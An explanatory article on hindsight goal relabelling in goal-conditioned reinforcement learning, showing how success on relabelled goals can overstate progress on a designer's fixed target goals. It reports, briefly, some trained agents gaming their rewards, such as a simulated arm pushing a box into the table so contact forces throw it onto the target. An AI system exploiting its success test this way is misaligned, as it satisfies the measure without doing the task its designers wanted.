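# Success on relabelled goals and success on fixed target goals as measures of an agent's progress

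## Goals, goal distributions and hindsight relabelling

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward signal scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a goal, which can change from one attempt (an "episode") to the next. Researchers usually report progress as a success rate, the share of episodes that reach their goal. Early in training, most episodes fail. Hindsight relabelling makes use of these failures by replacing each episode's original goal with one that it did achieve and treating it as a success.

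Suppose a designer commands a robot arm to lift a box 30 cm above a table, but the gripper misses and the box doesn't move. The training program replaces the original goal with "box on the table, where it is now", recomputes the reward, and stores the episode as a success. The new label is accurate, and the training algorithm can learn from it, but the arm has not lifted anything. *Sample Efficiency in Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the method as presenting outcomes as successful "even though they may not be".

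Anyone reading a progress curve for such an agent needs to know which goals were used to measure success. If success rises from 10% to 80% on the designer's goals, the robot has learned to lift boxes. Success may rise just as much on goals that the program picked after the fact, even if the robot never lifts a box.

### What counts as reaching a goal

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action. An ordinary policy takes only the current state as input, such as joint angles and the positions of objects. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes the current goal g, so a single network can learn to bring a box to many different places. Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) gave an algorithm for goals that change as the agent runs. Most current work on relabelling starts from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (HER), a 2017 paper by Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues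 at OpenAI.

HER gives each goal a success test, f_g(s), which equals 1 if the state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. For tasks with a box the test is

f_g(s) = 1 if |g − s_object| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise,

where g is a point in space, s_object is the position of the box and ε is a tolerance. The agent gets a reward of −1 after every step that leaves the test unsatisfied, and 0 after every step that satisfies it. This reward is binary, since it has two values, and sparse, since a near miss earns the same −1 as doing nothing. An agent that never stumbles on the goal has nothing to learn from.

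Andrychowicz and colleagues tried the obvious fix, a "shaped" reward that also gives credit for closeness to the goal, but could not solve any of their tasks with the several versions they tested. In some runs the agent learned to leave the box alone, because a clumsy push reduced its reward. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues got HER to learn from distance-based rewards on a revised set of tasks, but it still did better with the binary reward.

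The chosen tolerance is part of the definition of success. The 2017 experiments allowed an error of 7 cm for pushing and lifting, and 20 cm for sliding a puck across a slippery table. Plappert and colleagues reduced all of these to 5 cm, and the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place* page, which documents the current version of the lifting task, gives the same figure. The definition can also specify when the goal must be met. In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, by Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), an agent in a maze succeeds if it touches the goal once, while a robot arm has to keep the box at the target until the episode ends.

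The box test also depends only on the box's position. In the 2017 pushing task, the agent found that it could press the box into the simulated table, and the contact forces would then throw the box out onto the target. The researchers had to add a penalty to stop this.

Relabelling also needs a map m from states to goals that gives, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies, so f_m(s)(s) = 1 for every s. For the box, m(s) is the box's position, so wherever the box is, the agent has achieved the goal of having it there. This makes the opening example possible, because the space of all goals includes every point on the table top, even if the designer only asks for points in the air.

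Andrychowicz and colleagues describe this assumption as not very restrictive, which seems right for positions but less so elsewhere. In Craftax, the survival game that Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) use in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, a single moment can satisfy "hold five wood", "own a stone pickaxe" and "have a furnace on your right" at once. The 2017 definition requires only some goal that the state satisfies, so it still holds here, but someone still has to choose which goal to credit. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) uses this freedom to make one achieved state a training example for several goals, each defined as a set of acceptable states.

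### Target, commanded and achieved goals

Pitis and colleagues distinguish three distributions of goals, and much of the confusion about success rates comes from running them together.

The target distribution holds the goals that the designer wants the agent to achieve, often called "desired goals", with fixed frequencies. In the 2017 lifting task it was uniform over a 30 cm by 30 cm square and over heights from 10 to 45 cm, so no target lay on the table. The 2018 version puts some targets on the table and some in the air. Pitis and colleagues (2020) use a hard version with every target at least 20 cm up. All three are called "pick and place", but an agent that can only push boxes would score zero on the 2017 and 2020 versions and would sometimes succeed on the 2018 one.

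A commanded goal is the goal that the policy receives at the start of an episode; some papers call it the behavioural goal. In plain HER, commanded goals come straight from the target distribution, so they are easy to confuse with target goals. The two can differ when a goal generator or the agent itself chooses the commanded goal. The standard software interface from Plappert and colleagues stores the current episode's goal in a field called "desired_goal", which holds a target goal only if nothing has replaced the environment's own choice.

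Achieved goals are those satisfied by states the agent visited, whatever it was trying to do. Pitis and colleagues count all visited states, including those in the middle of an episode, and distinguish the goals the current policy achieves from those the agent has achieved over its whole history. If an arm never moves the box, its achieved goals are just the box's starting positions. In the 2017 task, that arm has zero coverage, which is the extent to which the achieved goals include the target goals.

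Relabelling creates a fourth collection, the goals attached to the training data. It mixes commanded and achieved goals in proportions the programmer sets, and it need not match any of the three distributions. The goals also need not depend on what the agent did. For example, Matthews and colleagues update their network on each transition for all 512 goals in their version of Craftax, whether or not the agent reached them.

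### Hindsight Experience Replay step by step

A transition is one step of an episode: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. HER stores transitions in a replay buffer, a large memory from which the learner draws training examples. The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Collect. The program draws a goal and a starting state, then runs the policy with some noise added so that it explores. The robot episodes last 50 steps, and one action in five is completely random.
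2. Store with the original goal. Every transition goes into the buffer with the commanded goal and the reward for that goal.
3. Store again with achieved goals. For each transition the program picks one or more additional goals, recomputes the reward as if the agent had been pursuing them, and stores a further copy for each.
4. Train off-policy. The learner draws random batches from the buffer, originals and copies together, and updates the policy. "Off-policy" means that it can learn from actions which the current policy would not have chosen.

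In the 2017 experiments each training process ran 16 episodes, made 40 updates on batches of 128 transitions, and went round again.

If the box never moves, all 50 transitions get a reward of −1 under the goal "box 30 cm up" and a reward of 0, which means success, under the goal "box on the table, here". When the program adds four achieved goals per transition, which is one of the settings that worked best, four out of every five stored copies show a success even though the box has not moved. The people who built this method do not report that share as a measure of skill. Plappert and colleagues take their curves from separate test episodes, which they run after each round of training.

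These particular copies may also teach the agent little. *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (2019) treats them as misleading and deletes any copy whose new goal the current state already satisfies. *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) describes a related problem. The goals concern the object, so relabelling starts to have an effect only after the arm first moves the object, which can take a great many trials.

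### Which goals to replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four strategies for step 3. All except "final" have a parameter k, the number of additional goals per transition.

| Strategy | Where the new goal comes from | Does the episode reach it after this transition? |
|---|---|---|
| final | the last state of the episode | yes |
| future | a random later state of the same episode | yes |
| episode | any random state of the same episode | perhaps only before it |
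| random | any state met so far in training | perhaps never |

The random strategy fits the word "hindsight" only loosely, because its goal may be one that this episode never achieved, in which case the relabelled copy fails just as the original did. Even with the future strategy, success describes the stretch of behaviour more than each step in it. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *GCHR* that relabelled transitions have positive rewards "by construction", but under a sparse reward the steps before the goal is reached still look like failures, and relabelling guarantees only that a later step is rewarded.

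In the 2017 comparison, the future strategy performed best, with k at 4 or 8. The value of k sets the mix of relabelled and original goals in the training data. Relabelled copies make up 80% of the buffer at k = 4 and about 89% at k = 8. Performance fell above k = 8, and Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed this to the small share of original-goal data.

The choice of strategy also makes the distribution of relabelled goals differ from that of achieved goals. The future strategy favours the states where episodes tend to end. If it draws evenly from all the states that follow each action in a 50-step episode, the last state supplies about 9% of the relabelled goals and the first new state about 0.04%, because the last state is available to every transition and the first new state to only one. In a plain count of achieved goals, each would make up 2%.

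### Why relabelling is legitimate

Swapping the goal after the event looks like cheating. The defence is that the goal affects what the agent does and has no effect on how the world responds. Given a starting state, the probability of an episode factors as

P(a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … | s₀, g) = π(a₀ | s₀, g) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁, g) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The goal g appears in the policy terms π but not in the terms p, which describe the environment. If the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of the box, the box doesn't move, whatever goal the network was given. Pitis and colleagues describe transitions as unbiased samples of the environment's dynamics regardless of the goal being pursued.

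An off-policy learner can use such samples directly. Q-learning, for example, estimates Q(s, a, g), the total future reward from taking action a in state s while pursuing g. To learn about a new goal g′ it moves its estimate towards

r′ + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g′),

where r′ is the reward recomputed for g′, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. Nothing in that expression depends on why the agent took action a.

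The argument holds only if the reward can be recomputed for an arbitrary goal. For this reason, Plappert and colleagues expose the reward function in their environments, as the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* still does. The learner must also cope with data that Plappert and colleagues call "extremely off-policy". Ordinary replay data come from a slightly older version of the same policy, whereas relabelling changes the policy's input.

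Methods that expect data from the current policy need a correction. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new goal by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. This can be impractical. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, computed the product on their robot episodes and got a median of 1.9 × 10⁻¹². They instead used the ratio at each single step, which is biased but far more stable.

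Randomness is a harder problem for hindsight relabelling. Plappert and colleagues imagine an action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the episode. Relabelling makes this action look like a perfect way to reach whichever state came up. Each transition is still a fair sample of the environment, but the program chooses the goal based on the outcome, which introduces bias. The researchers warn that this bias could in theory make training impossible in extremely random environments, but say they had not noticed the problem in practice.

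All of this concerns what data an algorithm may learn from. It is no reason to use the share of successful copies in the buffer to estimate how often the policy would reach a commanded goal.

### Goals chosen before and after the attempt

Relabelled goals, which are assigned after an attempt, are easy to confuse with self-generated goals, which the agent or a generator trained alongside it picks beforehand. Pitis and colleagues separate the two operations in their general algorithm, where "select" runs before the episode and "relabel" runs on the stored data afterwards. A self-generated goal is an input to the policy, so it affects what the agent does, and the agent can fail to reach it. The program takes a relabelled goal from the result, so that goal had no influence on the behaviour, and under the final and future strategies the episode is certain to have reached it.

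Many agents use both self-generated and relabelled goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, gives a template in which the agent samples a goal, acts on it, and relabels the data before training. Such an agent might try to slide the box 20 cm to the left and move it only 5 cm. It would then have failed at its self-generated goal and succeeded at the relabelled one, but it would not have reached the designer's target, which is 30 cm up in the air. *MapGo* (2021) makes the distinction a little less clear, because it relabels with goals that a learned model of the environment predicts the agent could reach, rather than goals it did reach.

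When the goal is an instruction in words, no ready-made map exists from a state to a sentence that the state fulfils, so people or a second model must look at what the agent did and supply the instruction. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) treats this as the central difficulty. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape in instead. A vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) relabels the episode "put the tape in the bowl" and then checks, in a separate query, whether the robot did so.

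## Four different numbers called a success rate

A success rate for a goal-conditioned policy is an average over goals as well as over attempts, so its value depends on which goals go into it. For a policy π and a goal distribution d, define

S(π, d) = Σ_g d(g) · P(π reaches g).

Here d(g) is the share of episodes whose commanded goal is g, and P(π reaches g) is the probability that a new episode with that command succeeds. When goals are points in space, an integral replaces the sum. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) writes the same quantity as an expectation over goals and the episodes the policy produces for each goal.

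The same policy has a different S for every d. Matthews and colleagues give all their Craftax goals equal weight. On the set of 512 goals, their network that learns about every goal at once had a higher mean success rate than standard goal-conditioned networks. It did well on hard goals but worse than the standard networks on some easy ones. If those easy goals had enough weight in the average, the standard networks would have the higher mean without any retraining.

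### What each measure counts

Four quantities go by the name "success rate" in work on relabelled and self-generated goals.

| Measure | What it averages over | When the program fixes the goal | Needs fresh episodes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label success | stored trajectory-goal pairs, after relabelling | after the attempt, for relabelled pairs | no |
| Relabelled-goal success | new attempts at goals from the relabelled pool | before the new attempt | yes |
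| Self-set success | attempts at goals that the agent or its generator chose | before the attempt | yes, but training supplies them |
| Target success | attempts at goals from the designer's fixed distribution | before the attempt | yes |

Unlike the other three numbers, label success doesn't have the form S(π, d), which needs a goal fixed before the episode begins. Under the "final" strategy, every relabelled trajectory succeeds by construction, whether or not the policy is trained, and even if the gripper is broken.

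Suppose the buffer holds each trajectory twice, once with its commanded goal and once with its final achieved goal, and the agent reached the commanded goal in a share c of them. Then

label success = (1 + c) / 2.

An agent that has never reached an assigned goal scores 50%. Anything above that comes from c, which the program could have reported directly. But c partly measures earlier versions of the policy, which collected many of the stored episodes with exploration noise added.

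*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a system that builds a knowledge base from records of an agent's earlier runs. Relabelling changed the mix of records from half passing and half failing to roughly 66% passing and 33% failing, the ratio produced by adding one success for every failure. Task success also rose on all the benchmarks, so the new mix seems to have been useful. But the 66% is the share of records labelled as passing, so evidence that the agent improved has to come from the benchmark scores.

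Relabelled-goal success measures how often the policy reaches the same goals when it is given them as commands, so the policy can now fail. The arm that never moves the box has a label success of 100% on the box's old starting positions. In a new episode the box starts somewhere else and the arm can't push it to the old position, so the arm fails unless the box happens to start close enough. Relabelled-goal success therefore measures a skill, though the pool may contain only goals that the designer never wanted.

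Self-set success also measures skill, but on goals that can change from week to week. In *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the objective averages over a uniform distribution of goals, while the agent trains on a second distribution that the program periodically updates to suit the agent's current abilities. A curve of success on those training goals would connect points with different values of d.

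Pitis and colleagues plot such a curve and call it "intrinsic success", the share of training episodes in which the agent reaches its own goal at least once. In their block-stacking task, an agent that drew its goals at random from those it had already achieved had an intrinsic success close to 100%, but it did not learn to reach the designer's goals. Their own method, which picks rarely achieved goals, did learn to stack the blocks. Its intrinsic success was only around 50%, so ranking the two agents by this measure would favour the one that failed at the designer's task.

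The 50% resulted partly from a control rule. The program admitted harder goals when the agent had reached its own goal in more than 70% of its last ten training episodes, and tightened its limits on which goals were allowed when that figure fell below 30%. Such a rule pushes the success rate on self-set goals back towards the middle, however good the agent gets.

The agent may also control the test of success. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a representation of the goal paired with a function that measures progress towards it. In the agents they survey, both may be learned. If the progress function changes during training, success on self-set goals can rise because the test has become easier to pass.

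Target success keeps the goals and the test fixed, so only the policy changes. It requires additional episodes, and early in training it may stay at zero for a long time, which makes its plot uninteresting. It is still the only one of the four numbers that measures whether the agent does what the designer asked for.

### Forty bits

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduce HER with a toy task that shows how much label success and target success can differ. The state is a string of n bits. The agent has n actions, and action i flips bit i. Every episode has a random starting string and a random target string. The agent receives −1 at each step unless it is at the target. An episode lasts n steps and succeeds if the agent reaches the target at any step.

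The task is trivial for anyone who understands it, since it only requires flipping the bits that differ. With 40 bits, this takes 20 flips on average and at most 40.

An untrained agent has almost no chance. If it flips bits without regard to the target, it visits at most 40 new strings in 40 steps. There are 2⁴⁰ possible strings, about 1.1 trillion, and the target is equally likely to be any of them. So

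P(hit the target) ≤ 40 / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹,

or at most about one success in 27 billion episodes. Until the first success every reward is −1, and the agent has no way to tell a good flip from a bad one. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that techniques which encourage exploration don't help here. The agent already visits plenty of different states, and the space is simply too big to search.

Relabelling adds a second copy of each stored episode, with the string the episode ended on as its target. That copy always contains a success, at the last step if not earlier, so at least half of the replayed trajectories contain a reward other than −1 from the first episode. Label success rises from almost zero to 50% while the policy is still flipping bits at random.

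The researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by the Q-learning rule from the previous section. Without HER, it solved the task only up to 13 bits; with HER, it solved the task up to 50 bits. At 13 bits the bound is 13/8,192, or about one lucky episode in 630, which is apparently often enough to learn from.

At 40 bits, one agent fails and the other succeeds. Label success on the relabelled copies would be 100% for both, because the program could relabel the failing agent's episodes just as easily. If the original copies are counted as well, the failing agent gets 50% and the successful one gets close to 100%. That difference comes entirely from the originals, whose commanded goals in this task are the target goals, so the combined rate is target success rescaled to run from 50% to 100%.

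Relabelled-goal success would probably have been a better stand-in. On average, forty random flips leave the string about 17 bits from where it started, and a random target is 20 bits away. Relabelled goals and targets are therefore similar problems, and an agent that can solve one should be able to solve the other. In the lifting task, they are not similar when the relabelled goals lie on the table and the targets are in the air.

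### Splitting a rise into competence and goal mix

When a measured success rate goes up during training, the policy may have improved, or the goals may have become easier, or both. Suppose the first measurement used policy p0 and goal distribution d0, and the second used p1 and d1. Adding and subtracting S(p1, d0) gives

S(p1, d1) − S(p0, d0) = [S(p1, d0) − S(p0, d0)] + [S(p1, d1) − S(p1, d0)].

The first bracket compares the two policies on the same goals, so it measures the change in competence at a fixed goal mix. The second compares two sets of goals under the same policy, so it measures the effect of changing that mix.

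Here is an invented example. A designer wants a robot arm to put a box in various places, 20% of them on the table and 80% in the air. At the start of training the arm succeeds on half the table goals and none of the air goals. Training raises its success on table goals to 0.9. Success on air goals stays at 0, perhaps because the arm never happens to grasp the box. Meanwhile the program that picks the training goals has drifted towards goals the arm can reach, and the training mix is now 95% table and 5% air. The three rates are

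- S(p0, d0) = 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.10
- S(p1, d0) = 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.18
- S(p1, d1) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855

The robot's success rate on the training curve climbs from 10% to 85.5%, but its success rate on the designer's goals rises only from 10% to 18%. Of the 75.5-point rise in the training curve, 8 points come from greater competence at the original mix of goals and 67.5 points, or 89%, come from the change in the mix.

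The arm in this example got better at something, but the measured success rate can rise even if the policy doesn't change. Suppose success on table goals stays at 0.5 while the mix of goals shifts as before. The rate on the training curve still rises nearly fivefold, from 0.10 to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, while target success stays at exactly 0.10.

Demographers face the same problem. Two towns can have different death rates because people of the same age die at different rates, or because one town has more old people. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out the method Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for separating the two effects. The split depends on what one holds fixed, since one could give the old policy the new mix instead of giving the new policy the old mix. Kitagawa's two-part formula averages the weights of the two groups, and her three-part formula adds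 a term for the interaction. For the invented robot, the two formulas give the following results.

| Split of the 0.755 rise | Competence | Change of mix | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare policies on the old mix | 0.08 | 0.675 | none |
| Compare policies on the new mix | 0.38 | 0.375 | none |
| Average the weights | 0.23 | 0.525 | none |
| Three parts | 0.08 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

The arithmetic in all four rows is correct. Someone who wanted to make the robot look good could choose the second row, which attributes half of the rise to competence, but that row measures competence on a mix with 95% table goals instead of on the target mix. Averaging the weights is reasonable when neither population matters more, as with two towns, but here the target mix matters more. Comparing the policies on the old mix gives a competence term equal to the change in target success, because in this example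 the old mix is the target mix.

That last condition is easy to overlook. If the first measurement already used training goals that differed from the targets, neither bracket in the formula gives the change in target success. Measuring that change requires running both policies on the target distribution and subtracting one success rate from the other.

Reweighting also requires that the training log contain every kind of goal in the target set. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the same kind of telescoping sum for ordinary predictive models, and separates a change in the inputs from a change in how outcomes depend on them. It compares the second kind only on a shared distribution of inputs that occur in both datasets, since we can't use data from one place to tell how a model does on cases that occur only in the other. In the robot example, 1,000 training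 episodes at the new mix would include about 50 air goals, enough for a rough estimate. If the mix had gone to 100% table goals, the log would contain no air goals, and recovering target success would require new episodes with air goals because no reweighting of the log could do it.

The split also depends on how finely one sorts the goals. Suppose the generator keeps 95% table goals but gradually moves them closer to where the box starts. With only two categories, table and air, the resulting rise in success on table goals would count as improvement in the policy. Sorting by distance as well would show that the goals had become closer. The same problem can arise in any category that contains both easy and hard goals.

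Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the rates and proportions, not the individual records. A reader of a published robot experiment could therefore do the whole calculation if the paper listed the success rate for each kind of goal and its share of the episodes, but not if it reported only the overall average.

### Borderline cases

**Achieved goals that the designer also wanted.** Relabelled goals sometimes fall inside the target set. In the 2018 lifting task, some targets are on the table, so a box that misses its commanded spot may come to rest on another spot that the designer might also have asked for. This should not count as target success, because the box still missed the commanded spot.

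The definition of target success excludes episodes in which the agent reaches a target goal other than the one it was told to reach. If a table has 100 equally likely target spots, and an arm ignores its command and pushes the box to one of them at random, every episode achieves some target goal. Coverage is complete and label success is 100%, but target success is 1%, because the box lands on the commanded spot in one of every 100 episodes on average.

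Such an episode can still be very useful as training data. Matthews and colleagues describe a hard goal that the agent has never reached on command but happens to achieve while pursuing something else. Their all-goals network learns a rough estimate of how to reach it. When the program later commands that goal, the estimate is sometimes good enough for the agent to succeed, and a second network then learns from the commanded success. They observed this sequence in their experiments, with incidental success coming before target success.

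An agent's failure to reach its original goal can also be informative. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) trains on relabelled goals as positive examples and uses the mismatch between the original goal and the actual outcome as negative feedback. That feedback would be lost if the log kept only the new label.

**A looser tolerance.** A policy that always leaves the box 6 cm from its target has a success rate of 100% under the 7 cm tolerance of the 2017 experiments and 0% on the same goals under the 5 cm tolerance of 2018. S has a third, unwritten argument, the success test, and the split into competence and mix works only if that test stays the same. If the tolerance changes between two measurements and nobody corrects for it, the resulting gain is counted as competence. If the program stored the final distances, one can easily recompute the earlier rate with the new tolerance.

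Success rates also differ in when they check the goal. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) counts a goal as achieved if the agent is there, or near enough, when the episode ends. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues count an episode as a success if the agent enters the goal region at least once. On the same episodes, the second rule gives an equal or higher figure. They also report goal occupancy, the average number of time steps the agent spends in the region, because it can differ greatly from the success rate. In their experiments, a simulated humanoid trained only to arrive quickly could lunge at the target and fall over. A lunge that reaches the region counts as a full success, even if the humanoid spends only a few of the episode's 1,000 steps there.

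This also complicates the comparison from Pitis and colleagues. Their intrinsic success counts a goal as achieved if the agent touches it once, and it is measured with the noisy exploration policy, whereas the block-stacking test requires the blocks to be in place at the end. The gap between the two figures therefore reflects more than the choice of goals. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require a run with matched tests.

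A fair comparison of success rates also holds fixed the starting states and whether the agent acts in simulation or on a real robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues began half of their training episodes for the lifting task from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box, so a success rate measured during training would have included episodes that were easier than lifting the box from the table. When they moved the trained policy from the simulator to a real robot, it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it with noise in the observed positions to prepare it for camera errors, it succeeded in all 5. Five trials are too few for a precise rate, but they are enough to show that a nearly perfect success rate in simulation did not carry over unchanged to the real robot.

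**A goal reached by accident.** If a clumsy arm knocks the box onto its commanded target in 2 out of 100 episodes, its target success is 2%. S is a probability and has no term for intention, so luck counts at the rate at which it occurs. Fresh episodes are what reveal that rate. Relabelling can take a single fluke and store it as a plain success, with no indication of whether the same actions would work again. (Flukes in stored data can also distort the values the agent learns, which is a separate problem.)

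Some goals are already satisfied when the episode begins. In the 2017 pushing task, the box and its target are both placed at random in the same 30 cm square, with a tolerance of 7 cm, so an arm that never moved would succeed in about 14% of episodes. Andrychowicz and colleagues discard starting positions that already satisfy the goal, which reduces that arm's score to zero.

*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) provides a similar check for relabelled data, the "achieved goal change ratio", which is the percentage of trajectories in which the achieved goal at the end differs from the achieved goal at the start. For an arm that never touches the box, the ratio is zero, whatever its label success. The ratio can be computed from random behaviour before any training. In the paper's experiments, it seemed to limit how well an agent could do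 by only imitating its own relabelled trajectories, since an agent that copies episodes in which nothing moves learns to leave things where they are. HER exceeded that limit, and the paper suggests this is probably because it also optimizes for reaching goals in fewer steps.

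## Whether the goals an agent reaches overlap with the goals it was given

Training on relabelled goals makes an agent better at reaching the kinds of goals it has already reached. The designer wants it to get better at reaching the target goals, and so needs a reason to expect the first kind of progress to produce the second. Andrychowicz and colleagues give part of a reason when they describe HER as an "implicit curriculum", a series of exercises that gets harder without anyone planning it. The full argument needs four premises.

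1. Relabelled goals start easy, so even an untrained agent produces examples of success.
2. They get harder as the policy improves.
3. As they get harder, they also get closer to the target goals.
4. The network generalises across goals, so practice on some goals improves the policy on similar goals that it has never reached.

In the 2017 description of the curriculum, the replayed goals shift from ones that a random agent could reach to harder ones. The bit-flipping experiment supports generalisation. Neither greater difficulty nor generalisation is a reason to think that the goals move towards the target, and later experiments are the clearest evidence that they may not.

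### Easy goals that stay easy

Relabelled goals start easy because an untrained policy has just reached them. If anything, they start too easy, as when the box never moves and is therefore already at the relabelled goal.

Whether relabelled goals get harder depends on which goals the program commands next. Suppose an arm can push a box 5 cm. If the program commands 20 cm, the arm might push it 8 cm, and relabelling turns that attempt into a slightly harder training example. If the program commands only distances the arm has managed before, the arm mostly repeats itself, and new positions come only from exploration noise.

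Pitis and colleagues tested an agent whose commanded goals were drawn at random from everything it had achieved so far. In a maze, it kept choosing goals near its starting point. They call this a "rich get richer" problem. The agent has visited the nearby spots most often, so they are more likely to be drawn as goals, which leads the agent to visit them again.

The researchers also isolated the effect in a toy model with 101 positions in a row, where only the middle one is known at first. When the program commands a position, the agent lands on it with probability 0.4, on each neighbour with probability 0.2, and on each position two steps away with probability 0.1. The researchers compared several rules for choosing the next command from the positions visited so far. Choosing the least-visited position spread the agent's visits over the whole row much faster than choosing in proportion to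 past visits or choosing evenly among visited positions. The landing probabilities are the same under every rule, so the agent is equally skilled in each case and only the choice of goals differs.

### Harder goals in the wrong direction

An agent can learn to reach harder goals without getting closer to the ones it was given. In one of the mazes that Pitis and colleagues use, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and has 50 steps to reach targets in the top right. It can detect walls only by running into them. If it learns to reach the end of a blind alley, it has mastered a harder goal than before but may be no nearer to reaching the targets. Straight-line distance doesn't reliably measure progress either, because a dead end can lie right next to the target area. Neither HER, which gave the agent the target goals throughout, nor any other baseline solved this maze within a million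 steps.

Lifting has a similar problem. *Solving the Real Robot Challenge using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes early experiments in which DDPG with HER was slow to learn to lift a cube, especially when every target was in mid-air. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an off-policy algorithm for continuous movements in which one network picks actions and another scores them. The researchers wanted a reward that depended on the vertical distance between cube and target, but they saw that relabelling would interfere with it. If the arm briefly lifts the cube and drops it, and the program then relabels the episode with a target on the floor, the lift counts as a mistake because it moved the cube away from its new target.

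They solved this by relabelling only the horizontal coordinates. The commanded height stayed the same, and the height reward kept encouraging the arm to lift. They still wanted the arm to practise at floor level, because an arm that has learned to push a cube around is more likely to lift it by accident. That seems a plausible way for easy goals to help with a different target. But the benefit comes from handling the cube more often, and the arm still needed a hand-made reward to learn to lift the cube regularly.

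### How far the network can stretch

The bit-flipping task gives good evidence that a network can learn to reach goals it has never reached before. Andrychowicz and colleagues list a training schedule of 200 rounds, each with 50 cycles of 16 episodes, run on eight parallel workers. Even if every worker ran the full schedule, an agent training on 40-bit strings would have visited at most about 51 million of the 1.1 trillion possible strings, or less than 0.005%. A random target is therefore almost certainly a string the agent has never seen, yet the trained agent reaches it.

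This works because the relabelled goals cover everything the network needs to learn. Every bit is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, and flipping a bit has the same effect whatever the other bits are. Relabelling helps less in the lifting task, because every relabelled goal has the same height until the box leaves the table, so the network's height input never varies across its successful examples. The network could learn to push the box very well without learning anything about what to do when the goal height is 30 cm.

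Changing how often the learner replays each trajectory can extend generalisation a little further. In *Maximum Entropy-Regularized Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sun and Tresp (2019) point out that the achieved goals in a replay buffer are biased towards what earlier policies tended to do. Their method replays unusual trajectories more often, which evens out the training goals but doesn't direct the agent to new states.

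Pitis and colleagues added this method to HER and tried it on two tasks that plain HER fails. The combination had some success on the hard version of the lifting task, where every target is at least 20 cm up, but made no difference in the maze. More even practice therefore helped the network generalise from the goals it had reached to the goals it was given in the lifting task, but not in the maze, where the gap between them was larger. In the lifting task, the buffer may also have held a few accidental lifts for the method to replay, though the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

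### When no achieved goal is a target goal

Without generalisation, an agent can learn to reach a goal only from transitions that reach it. Pitis and colleagues illustrate this with a table that stores separate values for each goal. If no stored transition reaches goal g, all actions look equally bad for g, as they did for the 40-bit agent without HER. Relabelling fills in the values for the goals the agent achieved, so its success on those goals can rise to 100% while its success on the target goals stays at zero.

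An agent can't rely on random exploration to reach a distant target, because the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps required.

To measure how badly the achieved goals miss the target, Pitis and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(target || achieved) = Σ_g p_target(g) · log[ p_target(g) / p_achieved(g) ].

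Each target goal contributes to the sum according to how often the designer wants it and how rare it is among the achieved goals. If p_achieved(g) is zero for any goal the designer wants, the fraction has a zero in the denominator and the sum is infinite, no matter how well the achieved goals cover everything else.

The designer of the invented robot from the previous section wants 20% of goals on the table and 80% in the air. With only these two categories and natural logarithms, the divergence is as follows.

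| Share of achieved goals in the air | KL(target \|\| achieved) |
|---|---|
| none | infinite |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.87 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.03 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.19 |
| 50% | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0 |

The largest change comes when the learner reaches its first few air goals. These give it its first examples of how to get a box into the air, which an off-policy algorithm can replay many times.

The order of the two distributions matters. KL(achieved || target) would measure how well the target distribution covers everything the agent has done, including the states it starts in. If every target is in the air and every box starts on the table, this divergence is infinite however well the agent learns to lift. Pitis and colleagues use KL(target || achieved), which penalises the agent only for target goals it hasn't achieved, not for achieving irrelevant ones.

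A finite divergence shows that the buffer contains relevant data, but this is still far from success. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say precisely which data is useful. They assume that data for reaching g becomes more useful the more often the agent has achieved g, and cite the success of the "future" strategy in support.

The starting states can also make coverage look better than it is. In the 2017 pushing task, boxes start in the same square as the targets, so an arm that never touches the box is counted as achieving goals all over the target area, and the divergence is finite from the beginning of training. Pitis and colleagues recognise this problem in a footnote, saying that both distributions should depend on the starting state when starting states vary. By that standard, an arm that never touches the box achieves only one goal from each starting state, the box's initial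 position.

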